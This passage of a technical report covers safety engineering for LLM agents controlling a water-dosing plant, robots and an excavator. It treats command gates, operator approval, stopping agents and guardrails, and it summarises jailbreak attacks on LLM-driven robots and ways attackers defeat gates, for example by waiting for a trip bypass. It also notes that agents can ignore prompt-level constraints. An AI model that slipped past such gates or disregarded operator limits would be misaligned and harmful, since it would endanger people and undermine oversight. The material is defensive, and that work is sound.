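Each range includes its lower end, so a PFD of exactly 0.01 counts as SIL 1. The relevant column depends on how often the function has to act. As Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains, a function is in low-demand mode if it faces at most one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. A barrier filter that constantly limits the dose would be in continuous mode if the plant relied on it for safety.

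### A layer-of-protection analysis

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) starts with the frequency of an initiating event and multiplies it by the failure probability of each layer, according to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025). In the dosing plant, the initiating event is a hazardous dosing command from the agent. Suppose the agent issues one every two years, the command gate misses 1 in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100. The frequency of water above 4 mg/L leaving the tank is then

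0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year

or once in 2,000 years. If the plant's target is 0.0001 per year, the result is five times too high. Every number here is illustrative, including the target, and real ones would need evidence from testing and operation.

A PFD of 0.002 for the trip, which is in the SIL 2 range, would close the gap. With the failure rates above, this would require testing the trip about every 41 days. A second shut-off valve would probably be more practical. Another option is to reduce the agent's hazardous commands to one every ten years, if the plant could find evidence for such a low rate.

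The standard limits how much risk reduction a plant may claim for ordinary control, so improving the gate would add little to the calculation, even though changing software is cheaper than installing valves. The 2003 edition requires the claimed reduction to be below a factor of 10 unless the control system itself meets the safety standards. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, likewise uses a failure probability of 1 in 10 for ordinary control in its LOPA textbook. The example already assumes about as much risk reduction from the gate as the plant may claim. Even if tests suggested that the gate missed only 1 command in 1,000, the plant couldn't use that figure without building the gate to the safety standard.

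The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) expands the rules on counting ordinary control as a layer of protection. According to the safety engineering firm Kenexis, each scenario can include at most two items from ordinary control, and a control failure that starts the scenario counts as one of them. If the agent is part of ordinary control, its bad command and the gate are the two items, so an alarm in the same control system can't be counted as further protection.

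IEC also sets a minimum for the assumed frequency of the initiating event. A plant may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous demands less often than once per 100,000 hours, or 0.088 times a year. If this rule applies to the agent, a vendor's claim of one hazardous command per century would not count in full. At 0.088 hazardous commands a year, the dosing plant's event rate would be 0.000088 a year, just inside the target.

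### When bad commands become frequent

An LLM agent that makes decisions all day could easily issue more than one hazardous command every two years. If it issues 20 a year and the gate still misses 1 in 10, the trip faces two demands a year and is no longer in low-demand mode. Simple multiplication gives 0.02 overdoses a year, which is 200 times the target.

Multiplication becomes less accurate as demands become more frequent. Once the trip has a hidden fault, the next bad command that passes the gate causes an overdose and reveals the fault, and staff then repair the trip. The overdoses therefore can't outnumber the trip's own failures, a limit that the chip maker Analog Devices also points out. With d demands a year and a test every T years, the event rate is approximately

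λ · (1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT))

For the dosing plant, λ is 0.036 per year and T is 0.56 years.

| Hazardous commands per year | Demands on the trip per year | Overdoses per year, by multiplication | Overdoses per year, allowing for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

The corrected figure of 0.014 is still about 140 times the target, but the correction does affect which SIL the engineers specify. Lundteigen and colleagues note that IEC 61511 permits either the PFD or the hourly failure rate in high-demand mode, without explaining how to choose. At two demands a year, meeting the target requires a PFD of 0.00005, which is SIL 4, or an hourly failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is SIL 3.

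A SIL 2 function must also keep working despite one dangerous hardware fault in high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode. Testing more often soon becomes impractical. A PFD of 0.00005 would require testing the dosing plant's single-valve trip every day, and Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent tests wear out the equipment. For SIL 4, IEC advises plants to consider changing the process or adding layers of protection. The dosing plant should do the same, or remove the agent's write access until it issues fewer bad commands.

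Kenexis argues that the threshold of one demand a year is technically wrong and that the frequency of testing should determine the mode. For example, a trip that faces one demand every two years is in low-demand mode under this threshold. But if staff test it only every five years, a demand is more likely than a test to be the first to expose a hidden fault.

Whichever definition a plant uses, IEC requires it to compare the actual demand rate with the rate assumed in the design. The dosing plant can count demands from the logs of the gate and the SIS. It should start a new count whenever the agent's model changes, because the old model's error rate may not apply to the new one.

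### Failures that happen together

LOPA requires layers that are independent of each other and of the initiating event. Suppose the engineers want a faster trip that calculates the dose from the pump rate and the water flow instead of waiting for the outlet analyser. To save money, they take the flow reading from the PLC's meter. If that meter reads too high, the PLC overfeeds chlorine and neither the gate nor the trip detects the overdose.

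If 1 in 100 of the agent's hazardous commands is hazardous only because the meter is wrong, all of those get past both layers and add 0.005 overdoses a year. The total rises to about 0.0055, 11 times the original estimate. Making the rest of the trip ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to about 0.005, while a separate flow meter would remove most of that total. IEC forbids sharing a device between control and safety if its failure would also cause a demand, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

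A shared power supply can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the valve. If a spring closes the chlorine valve when the power fails, the failure stops the dosing, and operators have 21 minutes before the chlorine concentration at the outlet falls from 2 to 1 mg/L. If the valve needs power to close, the same failure disables the trip, so such a valve needs a monitored backup supply.

Separate hardware can still fail from the same cause. If one supplier provides the software for the gate and the SIS, a faulty or malicious update could affect both. A second controller on hot standby in a DCS doesn't protect against a software error if it runs the same program, and Kenexis warns that hot standby does not count as redundancy.

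Two layers with no equipment in common can also fail together if they rely on the same engineering model. The gate's digital twin and the SIS's trip limit both assume that the whole 500 m³ tank mixes. Suppose half of it is stagnant, so that water spends only 15 minutes in the tank on average. The agent asks for a two-minute burst at 20 mg/L. The twin predicts a peak of 3.2 mg/L, so the gate releases the command. The concentration at the outlet actually reaches 4.2 mg/L, and the SIS closes the valve only after 142 seconds, when the burst is already over.

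Where engineers can't ignore such links, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* recommends fault tree analysis. A fault tree traces the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and the same flow meter can appear on several branches. The tree includes only the links the engineers have thought of, so it would not reveal the stagnant water unless someone had questioned the tank model.

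Another weakness of the gate's miss rate is that the misses are mostly systematic failures. IEC distinguishes these from random hardware failures because they follow from a definite cause, such as a design error, and engineers usually can't quantify them. Given the same command and readings, the gate makes the same decision, so an agent that repeats a wrongly accepted command will succeed every time. A miss rate of 1 in 10 is therefore an average over a particular mix of commands and doesn't give the chance that the gate will miss any one of them.

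### Attackers have no fixed failure rate

A valve is no more likely to stick when the resulting accident would be serious, but attackers choose when to act and learn from what happened before. The FBI reports that after the August 2017 attack, the Triton attackers got back into a file server at the plant to study how the plant had responded. An attacker who knows which commands the gate accepts will send only those, so the gate's miss rate against that attacker is 100%.

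*Cyber LOPA* includes attacks in the risk calculation by giving each step of an attack a probability, for example 0.1 for one way of connecting to the control system. In its worked example, the SIS must reduce the risk by more than a factor of 117 because an attack is possible. The method at least makes engineers consider attacks when they choose a SIL, and it may help them compare designs. But a probability of 0.1 can become 1 when someone publishes a new vulnerability, so it is a weak basis for claiming a rate of one accident in 10,000 years.

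A more cautious approach gives no credit to any layer an attacker could reach. If an attacker controls the dosing agent and has found a command that the gate accepts, only the trip remains, with its 1 in 100 chance of failure. That figure is too low if the agent can see the SIS's status, because the attacker could wait until the trip is in bypass. The plant should therefore block the agent's writes automatically during a bypass. If an attacker also reaches the SIS, as the Triton attackers did, only the plant's physical limits remain as protection.

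### Mechanical limits

IEC states that an inherently safe process design is the best way to achieve safety in most situations. In the dosing plant, that could mean a smaller pump that delivers at most 3 kg/h, which caps the dose at 3 mg/L at the normal flow. This limit does not depend on detecting anything or acting in time, and nobody can raise the pump's maximum output over a network.

Even this pump can eventually take the outlet over 4 mg/L if the flow falls below 750 m³/h or the chlorine solution is more than a third stronger than normal. If the flow is that low 1% of the time, and the agent's bad commands are no more common at those times, the calculated event rate falls from 0.0005 to 0.000005 a year, well within the target. But unusual flow may make bad commands more likely, and the real rate would then be higher.

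For the occasional high dose, the engineers could keep the large pump as a second unit that only a person at the plant can start, using a switch with no network connection. They would also need to control maintenance, because replacing a worn-out pump with a larger model would remove the limit without changing any software.

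## Human approval, takeover and stopping

A smaller pump and an independent trip protect the dosing plant without anyone watching. Operators deal with what those protections miss, by approving each command before it takes effect, supervising an agent that acts within limits, or taking over in an emergency. Which role works depends largely on how fast the process changes.

### Three roles and the time each needs

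A command doesn't reach the PLC until a person approves it. A five-minute wait is usually harmless for a request to raise the dose, but it is too long for a request to correct an overdose, because a dose of 20 mg/L takes the outlet over its limit in 3.5 minutes. Only commands that add risk should therefore need approval.

A supervising operator learns of a bad command only after it has taken effect. Suppose an alarm sounds within 5 seconds, the operator takes five minutes to decide, and the chlorine valve takes 20 seconds to close. That response is fast enough for doses up to about 14 mg/L if the outlet starts at its normal concentration, but only up to about 9 mg/L if the outlet is already at 3 mg/L. Five minutes is plenty of time when the agent is permitted only small steps, because it can then take more than an hour to reach the limit.

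Emergency takeover leaves the operator the least time to decide. After a jump to 20 mg/L, the operator has about three minutes at best, and under half a minute if only the outlet alarm works. The SIS has to handle events that fast. Operators are more useful afterwards, for example in working out how to restore dosing once the trip has closed the valve.

Engineers can assign people to approve an agent's actions, take over from it or stop it only if they know which of its decisions affect the machinery. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents to a survey sponsored by security vendors had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.

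### An approval that an operator can judge

Suppose the outlet reading has drifted down from 2 to 1.5 mg/L while the setpoint has stayed at 2. The agent concludes that the chlorine solution has weakened and asks to raise the setpoint to 2.6 mg/L. That is more than its largest permitted step, so an operator has to decide. A message saying "chlorine low, increase dose?" would probably get a yes. A better request would look like this:

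| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact command | Change the chlorine setpoint from 2.0 to 2.6 mg/L |
| Current state | Flow 1,000 m³/h, pump 2 kg/h, outlet 1.5 mg/L, each with the time of the reading |
| Predicted effect | Outlet settles at 1.95 mg/L if the solution is weak, or 2.6 mg/L if the analyser is reading low |
| Evidence | The outlet analyser only; no laboratory test of the solution |
| Alternative | Keep 2.0 mg/L and test a water sample by hand; the reading is still above the lower limit |
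| Expiry | 10 minutes, or at once if the flow or the chlorine container changes |

Given this information, most operators would take the sample first. Both predicted outcomes are within the limits, so approving would do no immediate harm, but it could leave a faulty analyser undetected and lead to a worse mistake later.

The command gate should fill in the current state and the prediction from its own snapshot. If nobody answers before the request expires, the setpoint should stay where it is. The agent can ask again with fresh readings.

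### Automation bias and alarm load

Operators can carelessly approve even a well-designed request. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An operator who approves 20 mg/L makes a commission error, and one who misses a falling chlorine level because the agent raised no alert makes an omission error.

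The experiments described here come from medicine and aviation, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

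| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The study staged the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a usable product would, so its figures don't predict error rates in practice. Operators might trust an agent even more if it is nearly always right.

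*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* found a much smaller effect. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). Participants gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain the smaller effect. A plant could easily do the same by asking the operator to enter a dose before the screen shows the agent's. The feedback helped on average, but that matters little where one bad approval can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

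Requests and warnings also compete for the operator's attention. In its guidance on AI in OT, CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error, and advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the dosing agent writes a setpoint every 15 minutes from 06:00 to 22:00, or 64 times a day, and 1 write in 1,000 is hazardous. A monitor that catches 90% of the hazardous writes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones produces about three false warnings a day. The operator sees roughly 55 false warnings for every real one, and may well dismiss the real one too.

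### When a second approver helps

*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias in AI-based personnel selection* describes a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone, so adding a second approver may not prevent it. Participants did better when the researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another flight simulation, making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias.

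Two approvers who look at the same screen can both be misled by the same false reading. If each misses 1 bad request in 5 and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 25. But if they miss it because the analyser reading on the screen is false, the pair still misses 1 in 5. For the request to raise the dose to 2.6 mg/L, the second approver should be the person who takes the water sample.

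Two-person approval is more clearly useful against a stolen login or a malicious employee, because no one can authorise a dangerous change alone. For this to work, the two approvals must come from separate accounts, and preferably from separate devices.

### The dispute over a human in the loop

CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop" because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The advice is voluntary and does not ban such control. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to create points at which a person can intervene. This would not require a person to approve every command.

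The case for autonomous operation is that an operator is a poor safeguard if trouble can escalate before they notice it. Operators also make mistakes, get tired, and can start approving routine requests without checking them. On this view, a pump that cannot exceed 3 kg/h protects customers better than an operator who approves 64 requests a day.

The case for autonomy is stronger for frequent small adjustments. An operator who spent two minutes on each of the dosing agent's 64 daily requests would need more than two hours a day and, at the rate assumed above, would see a hazardous request about once in 16 days. Because the limits on range and step already slow the harm a single bad write can cause, the operator's time is better spent checking that the analyser and the flow meter are accurate. Google also automated its cooling settings because of operators' workload.

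For rare, irreversible actions, though, the agencies' advice is sound. If the plant has held back a tank of over-chlorinated water and the agent proposes to release it to customers, a limit on the dose doesn't cover that decision, and nobody can retrieve the water afterwards. Waiting an hour for a second water test does little harm by comparison, at least if stored water can keep the town supplied. But a person's approval isn't enough by itself. Staff restarted the pump at the Californian water park, and an approval request should have to include the kind of information they lacked.

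The argument for equipment limits also holds only if the limits exist. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey of AI threats to OT by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. A plant whose staff don't know whether its AI can write a setpoint has probably not limited the values the AI can write.

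In the SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends both software checks and human approval. Software between the AI and the controller would reject values outside equipment limits, cap the rate of change and flag anything outside the normal operating range, while a person would sign off safety-related changes. This division is sensible as long as engineers decide in advance, without input from the agent, which changes count as safety-related.

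### Correcting an agent while it runs

An operator may want to correct an agent without stopping it, for instance by telling it to keep the dose below 2.2 mg/L until a new chlorine delivery arrives. The agent may misread a written message or give it less weight as newer text accumulates. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes typed overrides instead. The operator fills in a form, software rejects incomplete or invalid entries, and the accepted override appears at the start of every later prompt. Only the supervisor's interface can create or delete overrides.

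There are three types of override. A constraint gives a limit the agent doesn't know about, a priority makes a task more urgent, and a strategy sets a general approach for a fixed time. If overrides conflict, constraints come first and strategies last.

Tran and colleagues tested nine language models that assigned tasks to simulated robots in eight scenarios, with five runs for each combination of model and condition. The success rate improved in 18 of the 72 comparisons, worsened in 13 and stayed the same in 40. They excluded the remaining one because DeepSeek-R1 used up its output allowance before it assigned any task. When an urgent task appeared partway through a run, six models did better with an override, but GPT-OSS-20B's success rate fell from 80% to 17% and ASI1's fell from 80% to zero.

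These results provide little evidence on whether typed overrides are better than free text, because the baseline had no override. The models with an override also had information that the others lacked. The researchers entered each override before the model's first plan, so they did not test an operator interrupting an agent already at work. The robots moved in a simplified grid, and no human operators took part.

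Tran and colleagues describe a "hard" constraint as one the agent must never violate, but it is still text in a prompt. The protocol prevents the agent from deleting the constraint, but the agent can still ignore it. The algorithm also removes a constraint once the job it concerns is complete, which could be too early for a limit that depends on a chlorine delivery. In the dosing plant, the form should go to the command gate as well as the agent, so that the gate would refuse 2.4 mg/L even if the agent misread or ignored the instruction.

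### Stopping the agent safely

To stop an agent, staff should first revoke its write access at the proxy and discard any commands still in the queue, because asking the agent to stop is not reliable enough. They then have to decide what to do with the setpoints it has left behind.

Freezing the dose is right only if the last value was sound, which 20 mg/L would not be. Restoring the normal 2 mg/L is usually safer, but the agent may have been compensating for a fault. Suppose the chlorine solution has weakened to 45% of its assumed strength and the agent has raised the setpoint to 3 mg/L, which keeps the outlet concentration at 1.35 mg/L. If staff restore the setpoint to 2 mg/L, the outlet concentration falls below 1 mg/L after 45 minutes. Staff should therefore check the agent's recent changes and test the water within those 45 minutes.

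If the agent was driving an actuator directly, the controller that replaces it should start from the actuator's present position, which engineers call bumpless transfer. With a PID controller, software sets the accumulated-error term just before the switch so that the controller's first output matches the agent's last. For example, if a dosing pump is running at 2.6 kg/h and the controller's other terms add up to 0.2 kg/h, the accumulated term starts at 2.4 kg/h. The controller then corrects the rate gradually. This matters more for a steam valve, where a sudden change could trip other equipment, than for dosing into a tank, which smooths out the change. If the agent's last output was dangerous, the controller should go straight to a safe value instead of matching it.

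An emergency stop should put each piece of equipment into a state that engineers have chosen for it, and some equipment may have to keep running. Cutting the power is quick and software cannot block it, but it can leave the process unsafe. Switching off the agent's computer leaves the agent's last setpoint in the PLC. Switching off the whole dosing system stops the chlorine while water may continue to flow, and it also turns off the analyser and the screen that would show the problem. In a chemical reactor, a power cut can stop the cooling pump while the reaction continues to produce heat.

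Next, staff need to confirm the real state of the plant by comparing the pump rate with the setpoint, testing the water by hand and checking that nobody has altered the PLC's program or limits. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. If an attack has damaged the controller, staff may not be able to tell whether a restored backup is correct. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can be replaced* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, says that some plants have restored a controller to a state nobody could confirm as correct, because the engineer who understood it had left.

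### Running the plant by hand

After an ordinary agent failure, the PLC can run the dosing plant on its own. If an attacker may have reached the PLC or the supervisory system, operators might have to disconnect those too. The OT Cyber Coalition, a membership group in Washington, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security.

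Many plants can't count on being able to run safely by hand for long. In a SANS (2026) industrial security survey of 696 practitioners, presented in November, only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe manual production for more than 48 hours without a central SCADA or DCS. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026). These figures are respondents' own estimates, and they concern the loss of central control, which is much harder to cope with than the loss of an AI agent alone.

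Other SANS surveys give more reassuring figures, but none includes figures for how long a plant could keep running by hand. In a survey of water facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could run by hand without SCADA or DCS. In another survey, 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. A plant can pass a two-hour exercise and still lack the staff to run by hand for two days. In the dosing plant, the outlet can fall below its lower limit 21 minutes after dosing stops, so somebody would have to check it about every 20 minutes, or 144 times in 48 hours, including two nights.

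Security chiefs appear more confident than the people who would do this work. All those who answered the 2026 survey expected the plant to keep running through a full compromise of its office IT, and 62% expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. Practitioners answered a different question, and the sample of security chiefs was smaller, so the gap is only suggestive. But Help Net Security reports that the chiefs required plant managers and front-line engineers and operators to attend only 58% of their discussion exercises for OT incidents, compared with 83% for office security staff.

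SANS advises plants to test their plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the process by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). The dosing plant could also switch the agent off for one shift a month and have operators set the dose themselves. They would keep their skills and find out whether the agent had been compensating for a fault no one had noticed.

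## Industrial robots and mobile machines

The dosing plant's operators have at best about three minutes to stop an overdose. If a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s, the two close a one-metre gap in 0.38 seconds. No operator can take over in that time, so automatic equipment has to prevent the collision.

The dosing plant's limits apply at one tank outlet, whereas which movements are safe for a robot depends on where the arm and the people near it are at that moment. A command to swing the arm left may be harmless at one moment but break someone's wrist if the arm carries it out a second later. However, stopping a fixed arm is usually safe, while stopping the chlorine eventually leaves the water under-disinfected.

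### The robot safety standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation in a working cell. The 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots that share a workspace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one. It notes that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole application and not on the robot alone. For example, a slow, light arm can still injure someone if it is holding a knife.

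The standard covers four ways to protect people who share a space with a robot. In a monitored standstill, the robot stops but keeps its power, and a safety function checks that it stays still. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. Power and force limiting lets people touch the robot but keeps the force and pressure of contact below set limits. In hand guiding, a person steers the robot directly.

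The force limits cover 29 regions of the body. Separate limits apply to a blow from which the body part can recoil and to a clamping contact that traps it. Companies that rely on these limits now have to measure the forces and pressures on the installed robot.

The safety functions must also be reliable. Most industrial robots are in Class II, and their safety functions generally have to reach SIL 2 or the equivalent machinery rating. Class I robots need only SIL 1, but their moving parts must weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s.

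The new edition also requires companies to assess cyber threats and protect safety settings against unauthorised changes. The US version treats cyber threats as part of the overall safety risk, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Protecting safety settings means giving an AI agent no permission to change the robot's speed limit or protective zone.

### How far away a person must be

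The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and a moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which Hartmann and colleagues say is now a binding part of ISO 10218:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

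For constant speeds v_h (person) and v_r (robot), a reaction time T_r and a stopping time T_s, the first two terms are

S_h = v_h · (T_r + T_s) and S_r = v_r · T_r

Engineers assume a person moves at 1.6 m/s if nothing measures their speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m (S_h) in that time. The robot travels 0.1 m (S_r) before it starts braking and another 0.15 m while braking steadily. These distances add up to 0.89 m, before adding the sensor and position margins.

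Suppose the robot now waits for a two-second LLM call before it decides to stop. The person and the robot together cover 2.6 m each second, so the call adds 5.2 m and the 0.74 m becomes 5.94 m. The worst case may be longer. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) found the longest delays when an event happened just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice. If the LLM call also had to run twice, it would add 10.4 m, which is more space than many robot cells have.

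A fast robot can work close to people if it reacts and stops quickly enough. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates that an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 0.1 seconds needs a separation distance of only 0.24 m, before allowances for the sensor's detection delay and uncertainty in the person's measured position.

A laser scanner monitors a typical cell. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when the warning field is clear, slows in proportion to how far a person has entered it, and stops when someone enters the protective field. If the fields ended at 2.4 m and 1.2 m, the robot would run at half speed with a person at 1.8 m. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via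 Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead encodes the rule in a barrier function. The function uses the smallest distance predicted during braking, because the current distance may be considerably larger.

The required distance also changes with the robot's condition. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates 1.90 m for a robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², including 0.33 m of margins. It warns that heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors affect the result. If a heavy load halved the deceleration, the distance would rise to 2.95 m.

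Learned software can be part of this loop if engineers know its longest delay. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate people's body parts and slow the robot accordingly, which cut the time per task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. But they measured each network's delay for only five minutes, so delays longer than those they recorded could still occur, and they say their system is not certified.

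An LLM that takes seconds to answer, with no firm upper limit, can't meet this condition. Systems outside the model must therefore detect people, calculate the separation, limit speed and force, stop the robot and hold it still. Permission to restart after a safety stop must also come from outside the model. The model can choose which part to pick up next or propose a route, because the robot can safely wait for those decisions.

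### Machines that are dangerous to switch off

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid robot makes it fall, possibly onto someone. Machinery standards, however, are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The humanoid's safe state is standing still, which it can hold only while its balancing software works.

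Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a humanoid moves small cubes between two workstations. A conveyor encloses most of the cell, and the open side has a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything crossing it. When a person breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated PLC sends the robot a wireless command to stop and remain standing. The robot can't move again until someone resets the system.

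Engineers can calculate failure rates for the light curtain and the PLC by standard methods. The pair of switches that cut the power in the final step of a conventional Siemens emergency stop also has a known failure rate. In the humanoid, the final step depends on balancing software on an ordinary computer, for which no such rate exists, so Ding and colleagues claim no certification for the complete system. Until someone can certify that step, keeping people out of the cell while the robot walks is the safer choice.

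### One permission for one motion

Stopping a loaded excavator is also difficult, because a sudden halt can spill the load or strain the drive that swings the arm. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a 30-tonne excavator directed by an LLM. They wanted to prevent it from dumping its load in the wrong place, or in a place the operator had closed after approving the job, even if the movement was smooth and mechanically sound.

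The operator first issues a mission contract that lists the permitted dumping areas, actions and numeric limits. The LLM proposes an action, such as dumping at a certain point and speed. Ordinary software turns the proposal into an exact path for the machine's four joints and checks the path against the mechanical limits. A gateway then issues a lease, a signed permission that works once and soon expires. The lease covers that action, that path, that version of the contract and the machine's starting position. If an attacker substitutes another path, the lease no longer matches, even if the operator would have allowed that path.

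Just before the motion starts, the gateway locks its own records and the list of withdrawn permissions and makes a commit-time check of the kind described earlier. It also checks that the joints are within about 6 degrees of the approved starting position. It then marks the lease as used and releases the path.

While the excavator moves, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds whether the permission still holds and whether the joints are following the path. If either check fails, the software plans a smooth stop that curls the bucket back to keep the soil in. The machine needs a new lease before it can continue.

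Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested the gateway with 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. It allowed no unauthorised motion and accepted every legitimate request. A simpler gateway that ran the full check only at approval let through 120 unauthorised motions. Another gateway, which required the machine to be in exactly its approved position, blocked every attack but refused 24 legitimate requests because the machine had drifted by 4 mm. An automated attacker that learned from each refusal failed in all 5,120 attempts.

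In a second set of tests, the excavator carried a full bucket, and the operator closed the dumping site at ten different times after the motion had started. The researchers repeated this in four digging conditions. The table shows the worst result for each response. The last three columns cover closures made while the arm was still swinging towards the site.

| Response to the closure | Soil dumped, closed before dumping | Soil dumped, closed during dumping | Time to settle | Swing back | Peak swing torque |
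|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, motion continues | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze the target position | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% of limit |
| Planned stop | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% of limit |

Freezing the target spilled slightly less soil but overloaded the swing drive and made the arm swing back by almost 25 degrees. The planned stop is better if anyone might be standing beside the arm, but the arm could still swing another 33 degrees before it stopped. At a radius of 8 metres, that would move the bucket 4.6 metres. Withdrawing permission therefore can't replace equipment that detects people and keeps them out of the arm's reach.

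The simulation also paused the excavator while the software calculated the stop, and the calculation typically took 142 milliseconds. A real machine would keep moving during that time, so the calculated stop would start from a position the arm had already left. The design assumes that the sensors, the path software and the operator's commands are trustworthy, and that nothing can reach the hydraulics except through the gateway.

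In a separate test, two small language models proposed commands. After attacks on their prompts, nearly all their commands were unauthorised, and the gateway blocked every one. A simpler gate without leases did equally well. The lease made a difference when something changed between approval and motion. In 32 such attacks on an unloaded excavator, the simpler gate carried out every invalid request, while the full gateway carried out none.

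### RoboGuard

The excavator's operator lists the permitted destinations in advance. But a robot moving around an office or a warehouse meets objects and people nobody listed, so software has to work out which rules apply to them. This is a question of semantic safety, which is about whether the robot should do the task at all with that object in that place, while motion safety is about whether the movement itself could hurt someone or damage something.

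Researchers have manipulated LLM-controlled robots, including commercial ones, into unsafe actions. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a two-stage system designed to block such actions. In the first stage, a separate LLM receives a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, a description of the robot, and the robot's current map of rooms, objects and people. The LLM turns the rules into exact constraints for that map, written in temporal logic. One such constraint might be that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. This LLM never receives the user's request, so a malicious user can't address it directly.

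In the second stage, ordinary code checks the robot's plan against these constraints. If the plan satisfies them, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the code rejects it and the robot has to follow the constraints instead.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on 70 harmful requests in three simulated settings. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe plan.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
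|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to RoboGuard from its inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| Attack adapted with full access to its map and constraints | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the strongest prepared attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and none with it. The simulated results are the better guide because the researchers could make those settings harder.

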